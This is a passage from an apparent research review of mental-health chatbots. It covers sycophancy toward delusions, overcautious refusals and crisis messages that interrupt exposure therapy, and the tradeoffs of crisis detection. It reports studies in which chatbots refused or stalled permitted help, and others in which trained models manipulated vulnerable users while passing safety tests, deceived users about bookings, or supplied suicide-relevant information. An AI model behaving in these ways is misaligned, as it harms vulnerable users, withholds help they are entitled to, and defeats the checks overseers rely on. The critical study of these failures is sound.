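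For each one, researchers would record whether the person asked again within two hours and whether they did what they had planned. They would also have to ask whether the person had turned to other chatbots or family members, since someone who stops asking one chatbot may be asking elsewhere. After 12 weeks, an interviewer who did not know which replies each person had received would assess their symptoms. If the early signals did not predict those results, developers should not use the signals as rewards.

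If they did, a second study could compare a model trained on them with the same model given only a clinician-written prompt. With the invented figures used earlier and a 30% dropout rate, the study would need about 270 people per group. The trained model should reduce symptoms more without causing more crises or making people avoid more of their daily activities. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* suggests approaches clinicians could use alongside either version, including monitoring a patient's AI use and helping the patient tolerate distress, but notes that nobody has evaluated these approaches for this purpose.

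Researchers could finish the first study in about two years, but the second would take longer. They would need to recheck the early signal after each round of training, because a model can learn to produce the signal without the benefit. For example, the man might stop asking about the cyclist because he has learned to live with the doubt, or because the chatbot has become so cold that he no longer wants to talk to it.

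## Agreeing with the user: sycophancy and delusions in long conversations

A chatbot that has learned to give people replies they like may agree with them when they are wrong. This tendency, called sycophancy, is especially dangerous for someone with a delusion, a belief that contrary evidence does not change.

### Four replies to one message

A man tells a chatbot at two in the morning that his colleagues have hidden a microphone in his desk lamp. He has not slept for three nights and will not go to work tomorrow.

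Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he thinks his colleagues are secretly recording him. In a sycophantic reply, the chatbot praises him for noticing, agrees that they probably are, and suggests other places to look for microphones. The chatbot could instead tell him that there is no microphone and that he is delusional. This avoids sycophancy, but the chatbot cannot verify either claim, and he may stop talking to it.

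In a third reply, the chatbot says that three nights of feeling watched must be frightening. It asks what first made him suspect the lamp and urges him to see a doctor in the morning. Without accepting his belief, the reply shows empathy (an understanding of what the situation is like for him) and validates his fear (treats it as an understandable response to what he believes).

In a fourth reply, the chatbot says that it can't tell whether there is a microphone, but that staying at home is his decision and a day's rest makes sense after three nights without sleep. It respects his choice without accepting his reason. Respecting his choice would not be appropriate if he were planning to hurt a colleague.

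His belief could be true, since some employers do record their staff. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define sycophancy as affirming what users believe, whether or not it is correct. By that definition, the first reply would be sycophantic even if he later found a microphone, because the chatbot had no evidence of one and would have agreed with him either way.

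### How training can produce sycophancy

Raters in RLHF may prefer replies that agree with them. The risk of sycophancy grows if a company trains directly on its users' reactions, because the person who judges the reply is then the person whose belief is at stake. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. (This is a different team from the one that proposed alignment plausibility.)

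In their therapy setting, each simulated user described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and then gave the chatbot's reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to produce more replies like those that earned a thumbs-up, then repeated the process with new conversations. The model had already had safety training and behaved well at first. When every user rewarded encouragement, it learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence.

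Not all real users would reward such advice, so the researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable. Their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the profiles did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

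A spot check could easily miss this. A tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. Having the model write out its reasoning did not help much either, because the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

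The users were simulated and the therapy conversations lasted only one exchange, so the study shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often that happens. A few months later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a related problem in a real product. The company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

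The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

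OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Within days it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the earlier version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, promised changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In its later account, OpenAI added that it would test for sycophancy before launches and block a release over behaviour problems even if users liked the model.

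A developer can also produce sycophancy without ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B. All five became less accurate on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

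On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', which does not match the increases of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user added a wrong belief to a question, such as that the capital of France is London. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm such beliefs.

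The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' errors. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but this accounted for only a small part of the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and agreement often occur together in the human writing that models learn from. People soften hard truths for a friend who is upset, and a model trained to sound like a friend may pick up that habit.

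The questions had clear answers, unlike many questions in therapy. But the researchers found early signs that the warm models also agreed too readily when users asked for personal advice. This matters to companies that build therapy chatbots, because fine-tuning a general model to sound kind is an obvious first step.

Sycophancy may affect people who have no delusions. Cheng and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that sycophancy makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and more reliant on the AI. A woman whose chatbot takes her side in every quarrel with her sister may see less reason to apologise and find the chatbot easier to talk to than her sister.

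### Ten messages that therapists handled better

Moore and colleagues, who also ran the stigma survey, tested how models reply to symptoms. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two each for delusions, suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. Each message had a yes-or-no question for scoring the reply. In one message, the writer claims to know they are dead and wonders why everyone treats them normally. A reply passed only if it told the writer that they were probably alive.

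The researchers sent some test messages on their own and placed others after the first 50, 100 or more turns of real therapy transcripts from clients with the same symptom. GPT-4o scored the model's replies. A mental health practitioner and a computer scientist checked 100 of them, with almost perfect agreement (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.96).

Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models all scored below 80%, even with the system prompt on good therapy, which had improved their results considerably. The table shows roughly how often two of the models replied appropriately.

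| Symptom | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Mania | nearly always | nearly always |
| Hallucinations | always | 60% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 80% | 80% |
| Obsessions and compulsions | 60% | nearly always |
| Delusions | 45% | 45% |

Both models did worst on delusions. None of the models told the person who claimed to be dead that they were alive, although all of them asked to hear more. Whether these replies should count as failures is debatable, because psychiatrists often explore a delusion before cautiously questioning it, so a good therapist might also begin by asking to hear more. The failures on suicidal thoughts are harder to excuse. In one message, the writer mentions a loss and then asks for information that could help someone attempt suicide. When this message appeared in the middle of a therapy transcript, GPT-4o recommended a mental health professional and then supplied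 the information.

Moore and colleagues also tested five chatbots that the public could use for support: Pi, Serena, Noni on the therapy platform 7 Cups, and "therapist" bots on Character.ai and in OpenAI's GPT Store. These gave appropriate replies only about half the time. In its reply to the person who claimed to be dead, Noni sympathised with their difficult feelings "after passing away". Each product answered only ten messages, so one reply changes its score by ten percentage points. The language models in the experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

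### Recognising distress without acting on it

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, tested newer models in longer conversations. They based 30 fictional people on 40 public reports of chatbots apparently reinforcing users' delusions. Some believed that an AI was sentient or godlike, some had become emotionally dependent on one, and some believed they had received a spiritual revelation. A language model played each person for 16 turns. The person began with ordinary chat, became increasingly distressed, and in the last four turns spoke of self-harm, suicide or harming others.

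Each person also appeared in a second version with the same opening and the same distress but no delusion, so a difference between the two versions should mostly reflect the delusion. A language model scored every reply, and its safety ratings agreed well with those of human raters.

In the conversations with delusions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the false belief in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and the three smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B, in 53 to 61%. Delusions also made the smaller models less likely to refer users to support. When OLMo's users spoke of harming themselves or others, 37.2% of its replies referred them to professional or other support if they had no delusion, compared with only 8.3% if they had one.

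When the researchers had the models assess distress before replying, the models identified at least 88% of the distressed messages from people with delusions, almost as high a share as for people without. But their replies often failed to act on that assessment. For example, when a person saw self-harm as spiritually meaningful, Llama 3.1 8B affirmed the meaning and did not mention help.

Warm wording can hide this failure. Among the open models' replies that validated the feelings of a person with a delusion, 73 to 81% also supported the delusion or enabled harm. Raters in other studies have often found chatbots more empathetic than doctors. Aquilina and colleagues argue that such ratings measure emotional polish, not whether a reply is clinically appropriate. They cite Scholich and colleagues' comparison of therapists and chatbots, among other work.

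The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are good news, since far more people use commercial chatbots than small open models. But the study did not cover persecutory beliefs such as the man's about the microphone. The conversations were also much shorter than those in many published cases, and the people in them were simulated. Aquilina and colleagues caution against reading their results as an endorsement of any model for mental health support.

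### What the chat logs contain

Moore also led *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations. The researchers collected chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from those people's families. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o and about 12% were with GPT-5, though the researchers could not identify the model for nine participants. One participant died by suicide.

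The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had Gemini 3 Flash label the logs. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority judgment of human raters 77.9% of the time. For some kinds of message, agreement was little better than chance.

By this measure, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. They attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One told a user that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The paper gives the share of sycophantic messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures include messages that merely summarise what the user has said to show understanding. Counsellors do this routinely, so a good therapist's transcript might also score highly.

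The chatbots' responses to messages about suicide, self-harm and violence are more troubling. The researchers confirmed by hand that 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence, they discouraged it in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives the rate at which they encouraged violence as 33.3% in one place and 17% in another, but the second figure may be the discouragement rate, given by mistake.

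These figures describe 19 unusual cases. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, and they had no logs from people who used a chatbot heavily and stayed well. The study can therefore show what happened in these conversations, but not how common such conversations are or what distinguishes them from harmless ones.

### Affirming, prolonging and causing delusions

News reports about "AI psychosis" tend to merge three separate claims: that chatbots affirm delusions, that they prolong them, and that they cause them in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

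There is strong evidence from test messages, simulated users and real chat logs that chatbots affirm delusions. How often they do so depends heavily on the model, and the results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that developers can make the rate low, at least in short conversations.

The evidence that chatbots prolong delusions is much weaker. In the chat logs, conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Moore and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to bring up love or consciousness. Conversation length also doesn't measure how long a delusion lasts. To measure that, researchers would have to follow people after they closed the app.

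*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of possible mechanisms, describes a case report by Pierre and colleagues as the first published clinical case of new psychosis associated with AI. The patient relapsed after returning to the chatbot but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, and either change could explain the relapse.

Researchers do not yet know whether chatbots cause delusions in previously healthy people. Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Such reports justify studying the question, but they have no comparison group. A person who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and search for hidden meanings, and each of these could lead to more chatbot use. Delusions have also long featured the technology of their time. A classic 1919 paper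 described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them. Augustin and colleagues suspect that chatbots differ from earlier technologies because they help to build the delusion, but call this an open question.

In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included allegations of addiction, delusions and suicide. The lawsuits do not establish that chatbots caused these harms, because the plaintiffs have to prove their claims and a complaint is not a clinical assessment.

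In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra and colleagues use simulations to argue that a chatbot could cause false beliefs even in people who weigh evidence perfectly. A simpler example shows how agreement can mislead someone who overestimates its strength as evidence. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance that his lamp contains a microphone, or odds of 1 to 19. He assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right, so he doubles the odds each time it agrees. After five such replies the odds are 32 to 19, or 63%. After ten they are 1,024 to 19, or 98%.

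If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the user's belief was true, its ten replies are not evidence, and he should still think the belief has a 5% chance of being true. But he cannot see how it would have answered someone with the opposite belief, and it may have given him correct answers about many other things, so he may mistake its agreement for evidence. This example shows only how agreement could strengthen a belief, since real delusions involve much more than misjudging probabilities.

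### Why long conversations go wrong

A language model writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. If it agreed at the third turn that a user's lamp was suspicious, that agreement is still in the text at the thirtieth turn, and suddenly doubting that the lamp hides a microphone would be an odd way to continue it.

The results of *Lost in Delusion* fit this explanation. The researchers measured how many turns in a row a model had accepted the user's premise. Longer runs were associated with fewer suggestions to seek help in conversations with delusions (a correlation of −0.44), but with slightly more in conversations without them (0.26). Runs of emotional validation showed no such difference. This suggests that the problem is accepting the premise rather than validating the user's emotions, though a correlation can't prove it.

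A conversation's length alone does not seem to be harmful. In the experiment with ten messages, adding long therapy transcripts slightly improved the models' replies. This is probably because a human therapist had written the earlier replies in those transcripts, which gave the models a good example to continue, whereas a chatbot in a delusional spiral is continuing from its own bad replies.

In a long conversation, users can also steer a model into a role other than the helpful assistant that developers trained it to play, sometimes without meaning to. One participant in the chat-log study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Researchers have begun to study this drift, for example in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). Moore and colleagues report that Geng and colleagues found models answered a moral dilemma substantially differently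 after only ten rounds of discussion.

Chen and colleagues, whose work Augustin and colleagues review, analysed 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o. The model adapted its language strongly to the user's first message, and users gradually adopted some of the model's habits. As each adopts the other's words, they can develop a private vocabulary that makes a strange idea seem established.

A friend would eventually get tired or object, but a chatbot can continue indefinitely. Augustin and colleagues mention a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking to one. Starting a new conversation might break the pattern, but one participant in the chat-log study had the chatbot write a message describing its personality, then pasted it into new conversations to bring the character back.

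### Available fixes and their side effects

Changing the prompt is the quickest fix, but asking the model to assess the user's distress before each reply can fail. Aquilina and colleagues tested this change on the four open models. When the user had no delusion, it cut the odds of a more harmful reply to 0.36 times their original value. When the user had a delusion, the odds were 0.97 times their original value (0.36 × 2.69), so the benefit disappeared. The model correctly noted that the user was in distress but still went along with the delusion.

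The only prompt that significantly reduced support for delusions had the model assess whether the user was delusional and then write a recommendation for its own reply. Its success depended on that assessment, which was often wrong. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from people who were only distressed. A person in ordinary grief who is treated as delusional may reasonably feel insulted. Having the model summarise the conversation before replying made it less likely to suggest help, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. Developers who give chatbots a memory of past conversations should test for the same effect.

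Changes to training also have side effects. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into their training data, up to 75% of the total. The model still encouraged vulnerable users but scored better on safety tests, so the fix made the problem harder to detect. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a separate travel-booking task it led the model to talk users out of booking, a subtler trick than lying that a failed booking had succeeded.

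Training chatbots to be colder might avoid some errors, but people in therapy are more likely to talk openly to someone who seems to care. *Lost in Delusion* suggests that safety does not require coldness. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about equally unlikely to support delusions, but Claude was more dismissive of people's feelings, averaging 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Neither approach has yet been shown to preserve both warmth and accuracy.

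Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or express love or friendship for users. This would rule out some harmless role-play, and people who value a chatbot's companionship would object. But a rule against such claims would be easier to apply than a rule against supporting delusions, because a developer wouldn't have to decide whether the user is ill. Moore and colleagues also suggest that crisis workers could review flagged conversations and join them, since many participants went through repeated crises and a helpline number may not be enough for everyone. Such a service would require users' consent and a detector with few false alarms.

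GPT-5.5 is the newest commercial model in any of these studies. The chat logs also include GPT-5, which still showed sycophancy and supported delusions, but there were too few conversations to compare it reliably with GPT-4o. Companies should therefore publish sycophancy results for each new model, measured over long conversations and with features such as memory on. A single score for short factual questions would not show how the model responds to a user's delusions over a long conversation.

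### Research still needed

Researchers could extend *Lost in Delusion* to persecutory beliefs, hundreds of turns and current models. They should also use fixed conversation histories. In the original study, each simulated person reacted to the model's replies, so conversations under different prompts soon diverged. If every model continued the same conversation from turns 10, 50 and 200, researchers could see how much the earlier text changes the next reply. They could then replace only the chatbot's earlier replies with sycophantic or careful ones, to test whether accepting the user's premise causes the later failures. None of this requires patients, and a university team could do it within a year.

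The tests should also pair each delusional message with one in which a similar fear is justified, and include ordinary religious beliefs that an outsider might find strange. A chatbot that doubted everyone would do well on a test made up only of delusions, but it would fail a woman whose former partner really is tracking her phone. In each pair, a good chatbot would ask about both stories, support neither without evidence, and help both people get safe. Clinicians should rate warmth separately, so that developers can't improve one score by sacrificing the other.

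To learn whether chatbots prolong or cause delusions, researchers need data that only companies and health services have. With users' consent, researchers could compare the chat logs of people who later developed psychosis with those of similar people who used a chatbot just as much and stayed well. The order of events matters most, because if the belief usually appears in the user's messages first, the chatbot is more likely to have amplified it than to have started it. Medical records would show whether symptoms began before the person started using the chatbot heavily.

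Assigning people to a more sycophantic chatbot to see whether they became ill would be unethical, but a company that has developed a better safeguard could introduce it for a random half of its users first. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a safeguard halved that share, a trial with about 67,000 users per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a trial in weeks.

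The count could fall without anyone getting better, because people might stop mentioning their beliefs to a chatbot that no longer agrees with them, or move to one that does. Researchers should therefore also interview a sample of consenting users from both groups some months later about how firmly they hold their beliefs and whether they are sleeping, working and seeing other people.

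## Too much caution: safety training that interrupts treatment

Developers train chatbots to comfort people in distress, decline dangerous requests and mention a crisis line when someone may be at risk. These behaviors protect many users, but some treatments depend on patients feeling discomfort, and a chatbot that tries to end it can stop the treatment from working.

In imaginal exposure, a form of exposure therapy, a patient repeatedly imagines a feared event, including its sights, sounds and emotions. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (2026) notes that the patient should stay within a "window of tolerance", a level of discomfort they can manage. A therapist therefore has to keep the patient focused on the event while watching for when it becomes too much.

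### How four models replied during exposure

Suhas and colleagues tested how language models respond at such moments. They used 250 scenes from synthetic conversations in prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient recounts the trauma aloud. GPT-5.4 classed 12 scenes as routine, 57 as showing distress, 175 as close to a crisis and 6 as involving an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 122B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS-20B then each replied to every scene.

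Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) scored each reply on six criteria, with a reply from a model trained on the protocol for comparison. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for three of the criteria: acknowledging distress, therapeutic appropriateness and protocol fidelity (how closely a reply follows the current step of the treatment).

| Model | Appropriate, routine | Appropriate, near crisis | Appropriate, imminent risk | Acknowledges distress, imminent risk | Protocol fidelity, imminent risk |
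|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Across all the scenes, every model except GPT-OSS acknowledged distress almost every time. A test of warmth alone would have missed the problem.

The most common fault was premature grounding, in which the model directs the client's attention away from the memory and back to the present. One client was reliving a car crash, frozen in front of oncoming traffic. The comparison reply asked only for a distress rating, which keeps the client in the scene. Qwen told the client they were safe in the room and asked them to take a slow breath. The judges flagged this fault 162 times for Qwen, 173 times for GPT-OSS and 139 times for Gemini. These totals count judgements,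 so one reply can be counted up to three times.

Gemini also sometimes mistook a memory for a current emergency. When a client recalled being held hostage and hearing sirens, it told them to follow the authorities' instructions and move somewhere secure if they could. In a third pattern, models inserted crisis messages into the exercise. When one client recounted a past sexual assault, Qwen treated it as happening now and urged them to contact emergency services or a hotline. The judges flagged crisis messages 139 times for Gemini and twice for Sonnet. GPT-OSS also gave 20 replies that were empty or nearly empty.

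### Cognitive restructuring and a mention of self-harm

The second part of the experiment used 146 cognitive restructuring exercises curated by therapists. Each gave a client's situation and an unhelpful thought, and the model had to challenge the thought and offer a more balanced one. All four models did well, with overall scores between 0.93 and 0.96.

The researchers then made 29 harder versions by putting a remark about thoughts of self-harm in front of an everyday problem, such as trouble with housework. GPT-OSS's score for completing both steps fell from 0.92 to 0.71, and some of its replies stopped mid-sentence. Sonnet usually did the exercise but often added a question about safety at the end. At least one judge flagged safety content in 31% of Sonnet's replies, up from 0.7%, and its score for avoiding unnecessary safety content fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Qwen and Gemini hardly changed,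 and no judge flagged safety content in their replies.

Suhas and colleagues treat Sonnet's additions as interference and call Qwen and Gemini robust. A clinician might well conclude the opposite. When a client mentions thoughts of hurting herself before complaining about housework, a therapist should ask about those thoughts because they are more urgent. Qwen and Gemini did follow the prompt, which told the models not to insert crisis resources unless the client expressed imminent danger. But asking about the thoughts is different from giving a hotline number, and a test should not reward a model for ignoring them.

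### How much the experiment proves

The most striking scores come from only six scenes, those at imminent risk. Three judges rated each one, so a score summarises 18 judgements, and 0.33 means that six were favourable. Even if the judges had agreed perfectly, two good replies out of six would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 78%. Sonnet's result is also uncertain because another table in the paper gives its appropriateness on these scenes as 0.33 instead of 0.72. The 175 scenes near crisis provide firmer evidence, and Sonnet still did far better than the others on those.

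The judges agreed poorly on whether the replies were appropriate (Fleiss's kappa = 0.272). Opus gave the replies an average score of 0.52, while GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90. After reading the disagreements, Suhas and colleagues concluded that Opus had recognised the exposure exercise and GPT-5.4 had scored the replies as ordinary emotional support. That is plausible, but no clinician scored the replies, and if GPT-5.4's scores are right, the problem is small. Reassurance also doesn't predict the scores well. Sonnet scored best and GPT-OSS worst, even though "you are safe", a phrase the researchers consider a protocol violation during exposure, appeared in 34% of Sonnet's replies and only 1.6% of GPT-OSS's.

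Suhas and colleagues do not report the instructions for the exposure scenes, so it is unclear what the models knew about the setting. In the hostage example, earlier messages made it clear that the client was in therapy. In their replies to the car crash, Qwen and Gemini referred to the client being in the room with them, so both had apparently taken on the therapist's role. But they may not have been told to keep the client in the memory.

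The cognitive-restructuring prompt, by contrast, told the models to stay in role and hold back crisis resources, and Qwen and Gemini did so. The difference in prompts could explain why these two models did badly in exposure therapy and well in cognitive restructuring. Repeating the exposure scenes with an equally explicit prompt would be an easy way to test this. The two models' better results in cognitive restructuring also weaken the researchers' claim that the second part of the study replicated the first.

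The experiment also does not isolate RLHF as the cause, because it compares four finished models that differ in size, developer and training data, and tests none of them before safety training. Models could have learned to soothe people in pretraining, since people who reply to a frightened stranger online usually try to calm the stranger. GPT-OSS's unfinished replies might have a technical cause, such as a limit on length. Sonnet has also had safety training but rarely inserted crisis messages during exposure therapy, so safety training does not make this failure inevitable.

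The experiment involved no patients, so it could not show whether the interruptions made anyone worse. One comforting sentence may do little damage, but a chatbot that ends every exposure early could teach a patient that she cannot bear the memory. That prediction comes from the theory of exposure therapy, and the experiment did not test it.

### When caution is right

A general-purpose chatbot cannot check whether a therapist has assessed the user or is available if an exposure exercise goes wrong. *TherapyProbe* (2026), which used simulated users to look for failures in mental health chatbots, lists exposure without proper assessment or supervision as a technique that may do harm. For someone who is alone at midnight and recounting an assault, grounding may be safer than exposure.

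Mistaking an emergency for a memory is also much more dangerous than the reverse. The chatbot may ask a woman to describe the footsteps outside her door when she needs the police, whereas treating a memory as an emergency spoils an exercise that the patient can repeat next week.

Models cannot verify a user's claim to be in treatment, but they already adjust their caution to other unverified roles. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on the same 19 cases in the voice of a clinician, a family caregiver or the patient, with no system prompt. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of replies to caregivers and patients, compared with 66% of replies to clinicians. The LLM that counted this advice found it more often than human coders did, so the true rates may be lower, but the gap appeared in all 41 models.

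Some of this caution keeps useful information from patients who don't know to ask for it. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked simply what the models would recommend, 92% of replies to clinicians included the drug, but only 18% of replies to patients did. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79%.

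### Refusals and misplaced crisis messages

Few users will ask a chatbot to guide them through exposure therapy, but many more are likely to experience excessive caution as a refusal. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who are confiding in a chatbot when it suddenly switches to a scripted disclaimer and a crisis number. The paper calls the resulting feeling of rejection "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and suggests that this feeling could increase the physical danger the refusal was meant to reduce.

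Evidence on how people experience refusals is more mixed. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals and interviewed 16 of them. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint. Respondents expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the immediate ones (3.49). Most of the examples came from complaints in the news or on Reddit, so they probably make refusals look worse than they usually are.

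The interviews suggest that problems begin before a refusal, when users come to expect support the chatbot will not provide. Participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits early, ask what a person means before refusing, and stay supportive afterwards. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested refusals informed by psychology, which scored better on several measures of quality. It also warns that a warm refusal can falsely reassure users or make a chatbot seem to have clinical authority.

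Better wording does not help when the question needed no refusal. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Ash, a purpose-built chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work. Ash gave no direct answers to questions that clinicians had rated high-risk, while three GPT-5 models directly answered between 34% and 79% of them. But Ash also directly answered only 5.25% of the lowest-risk questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate. The GPT-5 models answered all of these. A student writing an essay or a bereaved brother trying to understand the statistics would have got little help from Ash.

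### Why most crisis alarms are false

Crisis messages also reach people who don't need them, because even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when few users are at risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users are at risk. If the same share applied to a chatbot with 100,000 weekly users, a detector that caught 95% of those at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 143 people correctly and 999 wrongly.

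A developer could have a slower, more careful model check each flag. The second row of the table assumes that this model confirms 90% of the correct flags and dismisses 90% of the false ones.

| Detector | Correct flags | False flags | People missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 143 | 999 | 7 | 12% |
| Two checks | 128 | 100 | 22 | 56% |

The second check removes about 900 false alarms but misses 15 more people at risk.

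The assumed accuracy is realistic for a good detector. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), a filter from the health technology company Verily flagged 94.4% of the cases involving suicide and 1% of the others on Verily's own test set. Because about 7% of the test cases involved suicide, 87.5% of the filter's flags were correct. If only 0.15% of cases involved suicide, about 12% of its flags would be correct.

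False alarms also add up. If users who were never at risk each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm every week, 41% of them would have at least one in a year. In practice, false alarms would probably recur among the same people, such as a novelist working on a death scene or a nurse who writes about her shifts.

Correctly flagging a message about suicide does not predict what its writer will do. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reviewed 53 studies of programs that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The programs' sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, and the review estimated that only 0.1% of positive predictions would be correct in populations where these events are rare. Recognising that someone has written about suicide is easier, and is a reason to ask that person more.

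### What an alarm should trigger

With one check, there are seven false alarms for every correct one, so sending police to everyone flagged would mean many frightening and pointless visits. Having a trained person read every flagged conversation would be gentler but very expensive. At 800 million weekly users, the detector would produce about 9.1 million flags a week, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 38,000 full-time staff. The second check would reduce the number of staff to about 7,600.

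A chatbot can respond to a weak signal at almost no cost by asking a direct question. The response can then become stronger as the evidence does, for example like this:

| Evidence | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous remark | Ask what the person meant and whether they are thinking of suicide | A few seconds |
| Thoughts of suicide without intent | Ask about safety, offer a named service and keep talking | Some annoyance |
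| Intent or a plan | Urge immediate help and offer to connect the person to a human | An interrupted conversation |
| Signs of immediate danger | Have a trained person decide whether to alert a trusted contact or emergency services | Loss of privacy, perhaps an unwanted visit |

The last step needs preparation. Axios reported in 2025 that OpenAI was letting people add trusted contacts, so they can decide while calm whom they would want involved.

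A chatbot can respond to signs of risk without ending the conversation. In Ash, one program flags possible risk and a slower one checks it. If the second program confirms the risk, Ash shows a banner with crisis resources and the chat continues. This suits someone who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago but wants to talk about an argument they had today. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash and found three in which a user mentioned self-injury and received no crisis resources. They found no such case involving suicide, but psychologists reviewed only sessions that an LLM judge had flagged and Ash's detector had not, so the study may have missed some cases.

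The review also shows that an LLM judge can easily raise false alarms. In the first 10,000 conversations, psychologists found no risk in 231 of the 276 sessions they reviewed. In the second batch, they reviewed a session only if the judge had flagged it in at least three of four runs, and they still found no risk in 33 of 68.

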